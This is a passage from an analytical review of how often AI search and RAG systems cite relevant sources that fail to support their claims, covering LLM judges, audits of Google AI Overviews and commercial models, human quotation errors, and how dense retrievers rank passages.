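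These results show some progress since 2024, mostly in reliability across datasets. MiniCheck and the LLM judge both avoid the worst failures, but the expert questions remain difficult. Ding and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, to label 40 examples from each dataset as attributable or not. The models matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of the AttributedQA examples, respectively, but on only 58% and 63% of the ExpertQA examples.

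Across all 160 examples, the two models agreed with each other far more than with people. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83 between the models and about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found a similar pattern when models and people judged whether 7,793 summaries were attributable to their articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Both models did worse than a smaller model trained on human labels for the task. A study that checks one LLM judge against another therefore tends to overestimate how well either matches human judgment.

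### Why easy negatives teach a judge to detect topic

A trained judge learns from negatives, examples in which the evidence does not support the claim. The easiest way to produce one is to pair a claim with a passage from elsewhere in the collection. Suppose every negative pairs a claim about a bridge with a passage on an unrelated subject, such as tax law, while every positive pairs it with a passage about the same bridge. A judge can then get every training example right by checking only whether the two texts have the same subject, and training won't correct this. Such a judge will accept the museum's history page as support for the Tarrow Bridge traffic claim.

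Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested this directly in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that a model must label as supported, refuted or "not enough information". They trained copies of DeBERTa, a small language model, on comparable supported and refuted claims, and changed only how they built the "not enough information" examples. Some copies learned from near misses found by keyword search, which shared much of the claim's wording. Others learned from sentences in a cited paper that did not establish the claim, or from random unrelated text.

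Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on 54 difficult cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but two human annotators had confirmed that it was insufficient. This check was necessary because automatic methods produce some faulty negatives. Of 250 candidates in the larger pool, 10.8% actually supported or refuted the claim, or were ambiguous or invalid.

| "Not enough information" examples used in training | Correctly recognised as insufficient | Wrongly judged as support | Wrongly judged as refutation |
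|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses from keyword search | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Other sentences from a cited paper | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| Random unrelated text | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Sentences from predictable positions | 0% | 91% | 9% |

The model trained with random text accepted more than half of the insufficient evidence as support. It did very well on new examples with random text, so a test set built the same way as the training set would not have exposed the problem.

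The contrast was clearest with an even cruder method, in which the training examples used a fixed "no evidence" placeholder. The model scored perfectly on new placeholder examples but recognised none of the 54 difficult cases, giving "not enough information" an average probability of only 1.3% on them. Two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also fell from perfect scores to zero on larger sets of near misses. Training on all five kinds of example together raised recognition of the difficult cases to about 92%.

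A larger model can acquire this weakness through training. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that follows written instructions, recognised 96% of the difficult cases before any further training. That figure somewhat overstates its ability, because it chose "not enough information" for 45% of a wider test set in which the correct share was about 35%. It recognised 1% of the difficult cases after training on placeholder examples and 86% after training on the full mixture, which also ended its overuse of the label. The 54 cases all come from science and are too few to rank similar training methods, but the difference between 22% and 69% is too large to attribute to the sample size.

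Much larger models also have trouble with near misses. In one *SIN-Bench* (2026) task, a model receives a scientific paper, a question, an answer and a chain of evidence of figures and text, and must decide whether the evidence is enough to support the answer. With easy negatives, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B all scored 1.000. With near-miss evidence, they scored 0.250, 0.208 and 0.044.

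The paper describes the lower scores as near chance, but random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 0.5. These scores most likely give the share of insufficient evidence that each model rejected. If so, GPT-5 accepted 79% of the near-miss evidence and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 96%. Both models scored much higher, at 0.667, on the whole task, which also includes sufficient evidence.

The whole task has only 84 examples, so the near-miss figures are based on few cases. The setup may also make it hard to reject an incomplete chain of evidence, because the model has the full paper and, if the answer is correct, the missing step may appear elsewhere in it. A judge that receives only the cited passage can't find the step elsewhere in the paper, although it may still fill gaps from memory.

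### Human and LLM judgments at TREC

The evaluations at TREC compare human and LLM judgments on a larger scale, using answers that many research teams submitted. In the 2024 RAG track, Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and human assessors label the same 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited, on the same three-level scale. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of them. For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Part of that rise may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's label.

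GPT-4o was much more lenient than the assessors working independently, marking 18% of the pairs as having no support where they marked 35%. Among the pairs that the assessors marked as having no support, GPT-4o agreed on about 39%, but rated 44% as partial support and 17% as full support. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" when a passage had a similar theme to the sentence but supported none of it. This error matters most when measuring relevant citations that do not support the claim, and it raises the score when partial support earns half credit.

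The assessors made mistakes as well. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 pairs on which the assessors and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among the pairs that assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked full support where the passage offered none, perhaps because they already knew the fact. One extra reader cannot settle which labels are right, but the result means we cannot assume that GPT-4o was wrong whenever it disagreed with an assessor.

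Human and automatic judges agreed much more about whole systems than about single citations. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the submitted systems by average support score, the human and GPT-4o rankings were similar (Kendall's τ above 0.79). Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with the open model GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. Its ranking of systems closely followed the human ranking, while scores for individual questions varied more.

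A judge that is about equally lenient towards all systems can rank them correctly even if it underestimates how often their citations fail. TREC's results therefore justify using an LLM judge to compare similar systems, but they give much less reason to trust its estimate of how many citations fail.

### What a judge's errors do to a measured failure rate

Two numbers describe how a judge's errors affect a measured failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of unsupporting citations that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of supporting citations that it passes. If *p* is the true share of unsupporting citations, then:

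measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

In a hypothetical example, a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 citations from each of two systems. Of these, 200 from the older system and 50 from the newer one do not support their claims.

| | Unsupporting citations | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
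| Older system | 200 (20%) | 140 | 80 | 22% |
| Newer system | 50 (5%) | 35 | 95 | 13% |
| Older system, if the judge's sensitivity is 40% | 200 (20%) | 80 | 80 | 16% |

The measured rate for the older system is close to the true rate, but only because the 60 failures the judge missed nearly offset the 80 supporting citations it wrongly flagged. For the newer system, the measured rate is more than twice the true rate, and most of the flagged citations do support their claims. The newer system has a quarter as many failures as the older one, but its measured rate is more than half as high.

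Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the older system, this gives (0.22 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 20%, which is correct. But sensitivity depends on the kind of failure. A judge that catches 70% of unsupporting citations in a test set with many off-topic pages might catch only 40% when almost all are near misses. The measured rate for the older system would then be 16%, as in the last row of the table. Correcting that figure with the original sensitivity of 70% gives 10%, half the true rate. To correct a failure rate properly, researchers need human labels for a sample of citations from the systems they are measuring.

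## How often deployed systems cite relevant sources that do not support the claim

Most audits of deployed systems count citations that do not support their claims but do not record whether the cited pages are relevant. Onweller and colleagues score the same citations for both relevance and support, so their results are the closest to a direct measure of how often relevant pages fail to support the claim.

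### Relevance and support on the same citations

Onweller and colleagues had 14 language models with web search write cited reports on 130 research questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test for web-browsing agents. A program paired each sentence with its citations. An LLM judge then assessed separately whether each cited page covered the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

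They report a pass rate for each check but not the share of citations that passed the relevance check and failed the support check. The two rates set limits on that share. GPT-5.4 passed the relevance check on 93.7% of its citations and the support check on 47.7%, so at least 46.0% (93.7 − 47.7) were relevant but did not support the claim. The share is at most 52.3%, the percentage that failed the support check. The last column of the table gives these limits for other models.

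| Model | Relevant | Supports the facts | Relevant but unsupporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9–23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2–31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5–41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7–45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2–51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0–52.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5–61.1% |
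| OSS-120B (open model) | 68.7% | 24.4% | 44.3–68.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but about one in five of its citations led to a relevant page that did not support the sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, even though they are newer. Later models have since replaced all of these.

Several features of the design could make the support scores too low. The program applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it, and the judge considers each page alone. The judge may also miss facts further down a long page. The relevance check reads only the first 5,000 characters, and the paper does not specify whether the support check has the same limit.

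The judge's instructions are lenient in passing facts that are merely "consistent" with the page, but strict in failing any whose support is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its judgments by hand, but do not report how often it agreed with people.

These weaknesses make the exact rates unreliable, but they would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap between relevance and support. For GPT-5.4's support rate to match its relevance rate, the judge would have to be wrong about 88% of the citations it marked as not supporting the claim.

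The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions. For each model, Onweller and colleagues report the share of questions that produced a report with valid citations, and all of these shares are multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. That pattern fits 30 questions per model, not 130, so differences of a few percentage points between models may be due to chance.

### The search-depth test

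Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do by capping their tool calls, such as web searches, at seven levels from 2 to 150. They scored the reports in the same way.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supports | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
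| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Relevance stayed above 92% at every call limit, but support fell as the limit rose, by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop occurred between the limits of 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model that has to combine more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

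The test does not isolate that cause, because a higher limit can change how the model writes the report as well as how well it understands its sources. A model that has made 100 searches may write longer paragraphs with a single citation at the end. The program would then check that citation against more sentences, and the score would fall even if the model understood each page just as well. Comparing reports with the same length and citation style would help separate the two explanations.

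The size of the decline is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues do not give the number of citations at each level, so 78.6% could mean 110 of 140 or 11 of 14. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. That is about ten points higher than its score in the depth test with a limit of 70 or 100 calls. If two runs of the same model can differ that much, the drop from 37.2% to 16.7% at the last level deserves little weight. The overall direction is more certain, since both models declined over most of the range.

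### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the written summaries that Google places above its search results, and more than 2 billion people see them. Three audits from 2026 checked whether the cited pages support the claims in these summaries, and put the share of unsupported claims at 11%, 33% and 53%.

The lowest figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Over 40 days in March and April, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google and collected 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare the claims with the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed. The model could not find another 7.0% in the text of any cited page. One overview, for example, stated that Coachella festival tickets were available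 on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its cited pages mentioned.

Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, about eight on average, so a claim can pass even if its own linked page does not support it. Checking each claim only against its own citation would fail such claims, but it might pass some of the 1.4% that failed because the cited pages disagreed. The overall rate could therefore move either way.

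The "supported" group also includes claims that Xu and colleagues label "vague", meaning that the pages back them only in broader terms. For example, one overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. One of its sources gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only the usual length of the show. These sources are relevant but don't establish the 2026 time, so annotators following the stricter AIS guidelines would probably fail the claim. If all the "vague" claims counted as failures, the rate would be 15.4%.

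Other features of the audit make the failure rate too high. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers fetched the page. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health.

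Two annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They worked from the pages the judge had matched to each claim. But the judge is instructed to list no page for a claim it cannot find, so it is unclear how much the annotators read before confirming that a claim was missing.

### The Oumi study and Google's objection

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that the company Oumi carried out at the request of the New York Times. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. It used GPT-5 to judge whether each AI Overview answered the question correctly, and its own checking model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported every claim in the overview.

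In early 2026, when Gemini 3 was writing the overviews, 91% of 1,609 overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67% of 4,876 individual claims.

Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 158 questions produced usable overviews both times. Press reports gave the result as a share of correct answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, for instance, reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their sources rose from 37% to 56%. According to Webb, those percentages are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. As a share of correct overviews, the increase is from about 42% to 60%. Google's answers therefore became harder to verify over the same period that their accuracy rose from 89% to 94%.

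The Decoder reports an example in which Google was asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website but misread it, naming the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. On accuracy, Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on a version that Google has corrected. Errors in the answer key hardly matter for support, which depends on the cited text. But Google's point about the choice of questions does apply to support. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the failure rate on its questions may be higher than on everyday searches.

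Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and the article describing the study advertises that platform. People checked the judge on only 25 accurate overviews, where they found few errors. HallOumi++ also received only the passages that Google's links highlight, so it would mark a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

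### From failed claims to failed answers

A failure rate of 11% for claims and one of 56% for answers can describe the same system. If each claim fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, then the probability that an answer with *n* claims has at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 11% of claims are unsupported (*f* = 0.11), the probability that a seven-claim answer (*n* = 7) contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.89⁷, or 56%.

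The match between Xu and colleagues' 11% and Oumi's 56% is a coincidence, though, because neither study's overviews averaged seven claims. The table applies the formula to each study's actual average.

| | Claims per overview | Failing claims | Overviews with a failure, predicted | Overviews with a failure, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 12.9 | 11% | 78% | 58% |
| Webb | 3.0 | 33% | 70% | 52–61% |

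The last column gives a range because Webb does not report the support rate for incorrect overviews separately. The two studies found failures in almost the same share of overviews, but the share of claims that failed was three times as high in Oumi's study. Xu and colleagues split each overview into about four times as many claims as Oumi did, so each overview had more chances to contain a failure.

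Both observed rates are lower than the formula predicts, which suggests that an overview with one unsupported claim is more likely to contain others. Xu and colleagues found 64 overviews in which no claim had support, whereas independent failures would have produced almost none at that length. Variation in length also explains part of the difference, since short overviews are more likely to contain no failures.

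### Health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited overviews in September 2026 for 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations. They compared each statement with the pages cited for it, which is closer to what a reader would do than comparing it with every page in the overview. Using the public version of HallOumi, they found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements they could score.

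In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that advice.

Agnoli and colleagues also measured the judge's errors on their own data and corrected for them. People labelled 100 statements and found that the pages supported 67 of them. HallOumi wrongly rejected 16 of those 67 and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33. It therefore had a sensitivity of 30/33, or 91%, and a specificity of 51/67, or 76%. The correction formula for a judge with known error rates gives:

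(0.529 + 0.761 − 1) ÷ (0.909 + 0.761 − 1) = 0.433

Agnoli and colleagues report a corrected support rate of 56.7%, so an estimated 43.3% of the statements lacked support, compared with the measured 52.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected support rate is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction used only 100 labelled statements.

The support rate also depends on how the researchers handled unreadable pages. When a statement cited an unreadable page, they counted the statement as supported if another cited page backed it, and excluded it from the score otherwise. This excluded 2,618 statements. Including them would give a support rate, before any correction for the judge's errors, between 39% (if none had support) and 56% (if all did).

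HallOumi's strictness also raises doubts about Oumi's figure. If HallOumi++ made errors at the same rates as the public version, the 33% of claims it rejected would correspond to a true failure rate of about 14%, close to the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. Webb describes HallOumi++ as more accurate than the public version, so the 14% illustrates how much the measured rate can depend on the judge and is not an estimate of the true rate.

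Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder than those in the earlier audits, and they found slightly less support on complex questions (46%) than on simple ones (52%). Their focus on health is unlikely to explain the high failure rate by itself, because health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' audit, although that category contained only 74 overviews. Differences in the judges and in the pages they compared probably account for much of the gap.

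Overviews whose citations better supported their claims did not score higher on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write from memory and find citations afterwards, but they cannot test this with their data.

### Differences between companies

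Seo and colleagues collected a much larger sample, called CITETRACE, from ten models made by five companies. They asked each model 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, without telling it how to cite. GPT-4o-mini compared 761,495 pieces of cited text with the pages cited for them. It found what they call a fidelity failure in 30.6% of cases, with rates from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini.

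A fidelity failure means the cited page supports none of the claims or offers only tangential evidence. Answers that drop an important qualifier, or turn a cautious finding into a firm one, get a higher grade and do not count as failures. Seo and colleagues call the lowest grade "fabricated", which covers 24.5% of the pairs, but the pages are real. The judge agreed well with people on a sample of 200 pairs (Cohen's κ of 0.86).

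CITETRACE also has a "suitability" score, which rates whether a type of publisher is appropriate for a subject. An official health agency scores high on medicine, and a personal blog scores low. The score does not depend on the page's specific topic, so a government page about measles would score just as well for a claim about mumps. GPT-5 failed on suitability in 8.0% of cases and on fidelity in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on suitability in 30.1% and on fidelity in 12.3%. Because CITETRACE does not score relevance, the 30.6% includes pages on the wrong subject as well as relevant pages that do not support the claim.

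Differences between companies account for 88% of the variation in fidelity failures. The failure rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other, and GPT-5's rate was only 2.6 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5 mini. Perplexity's models differed more, with its reasoning model failing 18.0% of the time and its standard model 34.1%. The reasoning model also gave half as many citations.

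Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's search system matters more than its model's capability. Their method could also have contributed to the differences. For Anthropic and Google, they used the blocks of cited text that the companies return. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences around each citation marker, which can include text the citation was not meant to cover. They also could not fetch the pages behind 36.8% of citations, and forums were among the sites most likely to block them.

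In CITETRACE, the fidelity failure rate fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in those with more than 20. This suggests that a long list of sources need not lower the quality of each citation, although Onweller and colleagues observed that companies whose models cited more tended to have lower support rates. The CITETRACE result does not contradict the search-depth test, because the number of citations is not the same as the amount of searching.

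An answer with more citations is still more likely to contain a bad one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity failure rate of only 13.1%, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested search engines and deep research agents, which search repeatedly before writing a long report, through their public websites in August 2025. It used 303 questions, some on contested public issues and some contributed by experts, and measured "citation accuracy", the share of citations whose page supports the statement. GPT-5 had both the best score, 79.1% in its deep research mode, and the worst, 31.4% with ordinary web search.

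Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also checked every statement against every source listed in the answer, including sources not cited for that statement. They found that systems often cited a page that did not support a statement when another listed page did, an error that Xu and colleagues' method would miss.

Their judge was less reliable than CITETRACE's, correlating at 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any listed source, yet 58.0% of the citations were accurate. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant.

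### Earlier systems and human authors

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four early commercial search engines that write cited answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), using 1,450 questions and human annotators. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In one example, an answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The cited NASA page reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm that an exoplanet exists, which does not establish that the telescope photographed one.

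Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. A correlation so close to −1 was almost certainly calculated from the averages of the four search engines, not from individual answers, so it rests on four data points. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied sentences from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant to the question.

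SourceCheckup, a later test of medical answers, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Two of the audits above report its main result differently. Xu and colleagues report that between 50% and 90% of statements lacked full support, while Seo and colleagues report that up to 90% of responses did. The second version is more likely to be correct, because *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, also describes the result in terms of fully supported answers. The two versions imply very different failure rates for individual statements. If each answer has five statements and each statement independently has a 37% chance of lacking full support, 90% of answers will contain at least one such statement.

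Human authors also cite papers that do not support their claims. Medical researchers call this a quotation error and measure it by reading the cited papers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covers 46 such studies, with 32,000 quotations and references. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. Just under half of these errors were classed as major, amounting to 11.9% of all quotations. The lowest estimate of the overall error rate was 6.7%.

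A system that fails on a tenth of its citations may therefore do no worse than medical authors. Most of the AI failure rates are higher than a tenth, but the studies of human authors cover only medical journals, and their 25.4% error rate includes minor errors that some AI audits would not count.

### Which rates can be compared

Onweller et al. and Seo et al. tested five of the same models, and the results for three show how much the method alone can change a failure rate.

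| Model | Failure rate in Onweller and colleagues | Failure rate in Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.1% | 44.9% |

These three models rank in the same order in both audits, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails three times as often in one as in the other. Onweller and colleagues asked for long research reports and required support for all the facts in a sentence, while Seo and colleagues asked ordinary questions and did not count overstatements as failures. Comparing two models using rates from different audits would therefore reveal very little about them.

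The next table lists what each study counted as a failure and who judged it.

| Study | Unit | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, leading commercial models | Sentence and one cited page | Language model | 23–61% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Statement and one cited page | Language model | 21–69% |
| Seo and colleagues | Cited text and one page | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% |
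| Agnoli and colleagues | Statement and the pages cited for it | HallOumi | 52.9%; 43.3% corrected |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim and all pages in the answer | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.0% |
| Webb | Claim and highlighted passages | HallOumi++ | 33% |
| Webb | Whole answer | HallOumi++ | 52–61% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Sentence and the pages cited for it | People | 48.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Single citation | People | 25.5% |
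| Jergas and Baethge, medical papers | Quotation | People | 25.4% |

Rates for whole answers cannot be compared with rates for claims, because longer answers have more chances to fail. Xu and colleagues' 11.0% also cannot be compared with the rates for single citations, because a claim counted as supported if any page in the overview supported it. The 48.5% from Liu and colleagues includes sentences with no citation, which most other studies leave out. Their 25.5% for single citations uses nearly the same unit as the first two rows. But it comes from people judging short answers in 2023, so the higher rates in newer studies do not show that systems have become worse at citing.

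## Why retrievers return relevant passages that lack the needed fact

In a standard RAG system, the generator can cite only what the retriever gives it. Most retrievers rank passages by how closely they match the question and return the closest matches even when none contains the answer.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

A dense retriever compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe a widely copied design called DPR. They split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, and one model turned each passage *p* into a vector F(*p*) of 768 numbers. A second model turns the question *q* into a vector E(*q*) of the same length. The score is the dot product of the two, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds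 up the results:

sim(*q*, *p*) = E(*q*) · F(*p*)

The system computes every passage vector in advance. When a question arrives, it only has to encode the question and find the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* is usually between 20 and 100. This makes searching millions of passages fast, but the retriever never processes the question and a passage together, so a single vector has to represent everything in the passage before the question is known.

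Dense retrieval is better than keyword search at matching questions to passages that use different words, such as a question about the "bad guy" in "The Lord of the Rings" and a passage about the "villain Sauron". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages from DPR, a dense retriever, included the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword method.

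For the other 21.6% of questions, DPR still returned 20 passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't have the requested page. If a collection has no traffic figures for the Tarrow Bridge, the museum's history page may rank first because nothing else is closer to the question.

### What the training labels reward

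The two encoders learn from questions that each come with one relevant passage, the positive *p*⁺, and several irrelevant ones, the negatives *p*⁻. Training adjusts the encoders to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) ÷ (exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁻))) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives, and the loss is close to zero when the positive scores well above every one of them. Suppose the question is how much traffic crosses the Tarrow Bridge. The traffic survey is the positive and scores 5, the page on the bridge's history scores 4, and a passage on tax law scores 0. If the tax passage is the only negative, the loss is 0.007, so training changes almost nothing, even though the history page scores nearly as high as the survey. Adding the history page as a negative raises the loss to 0.32, and training then widens the gap between the two pages' scores.

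For each question, Karpukhin and colleagues' best model did train on one near miss, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The remaining negatives came from other questions in the same batch, which saves computation. According to *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025), a batch of *B* questions gives each question about 2*B* passages, only one of them positive. With the batch size of 128 that Karpukhin and colleagues used, 254 of the 255 negatives belong to other questions, and most are probably about unrelated topics.

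The positive labels used in training also don't show that a passage supports a particular claim. Three of the five training datasets had questions and answers but no suitable passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer's text. "Berlin has the best night-life" could therefore be labeled a positive for "What is the capital of Germany?" They also tested retrieval by checking whether a passage contains the answer, which can count passages that mention the answer without establishing it. Many later retrievers train on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries whose labels mark which passages are relevant to the query but not whether they support a particular claim.

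### Ranking before the claims exist

The retriever ranks passages for the question before the answer is written, so even a perfect ranking for the question may be a poor one for the answer. Suppose someone asks how much traffic crosses the Tarrow Bridge, and the answer gives the figure but adds that traffic has doubled since 1990 and that the bridge is the county's busiest. Both additions need a source, but the retriever did not rank passages for either of them. A broad request such as "Tell me about the Tarrow Bridge" makes this worse because it does not indicate which facts the answer will include.

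A system that searches repeatedly can look for a source after drafting a claim. This removes the timing problem, but finding the right source remains difficult. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a passage from a published paper with one citation hidden and let them search an academic index for the missing paper. Gemma 4 31B, the best model tested, found it 72.0% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, found it 49.4% of the time, and 59.8% after training on the task. Searching for the passage's first eight content words and taking the top result found it 35.5% of the time.

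These scores don't measure how often the retrieved papers support the claim, because Choi and colleagues accepted only the paper that the original author had cited and counted equally good alternatives as wrong. They also kept only cases in which at least one query built from the passage could find that paper, which made the task easier than an open search.

### Testing for sufficient evidence

Chen and colleagues ask whether a program can tell, before the generator writes anything, that a set of passages contains everything needed to answer the question. They illustrate their tests with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" Two passages together are sufficient evidence: one names the film's director, Bong Joon-ho, and the other gives his birth year, 1969. Chen and colleagues turn such a pair into insufficient evidence in three ways.

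| Construction | Question | Passages | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | When was the director born? | Director's name; his birth year | Nothing |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | Director's name | Birth year |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | Director's name; an award the film won in 2019 | Birth year |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | Director's name; his birth year | Birthplace |

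Each construction can leave a clue that lets a program pass the test without judging the evidence. Deletion, for example, leaves fewer passages. To check for such clues, Chen and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a scorer rates the side with sufficient evidence higher. Ties count as half, and random guessing would average 0.5.

Word matching is almost perfect at detecting that a passage is about a different subject from the question, but barely better than chance at detecting that it lacks the needed fact. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, shows this difference. The share of a question's words that appear in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones with an accuracy of 0.993. Accuracy was 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones that people had written about the same passage and that closely resembled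 answerable ones.

Replacing passages can leave a similar clue. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the replacements typically covered 4.6% of the question's words, by weight, compared with 44.8% for the passages they replaced. A simple measure of the worst-matching passage scored 0.941. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both the original and the altered sets, the clue disappeared and the measure fell to 0.510.

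Retrieved evidence can fall short in three ways. It can omit something the question asks for, such as a birth year, or stay on the subject without offering any answer. The needed facts can also be spread over several passages, none of which is enough alone. This last problem can cause a citation failure even when retrieval succeeds. If the answer states that the director of "Parasite" was born in 1969 and cites only Bong Joon-ho's biography, the reader may still not know that he directed the film.

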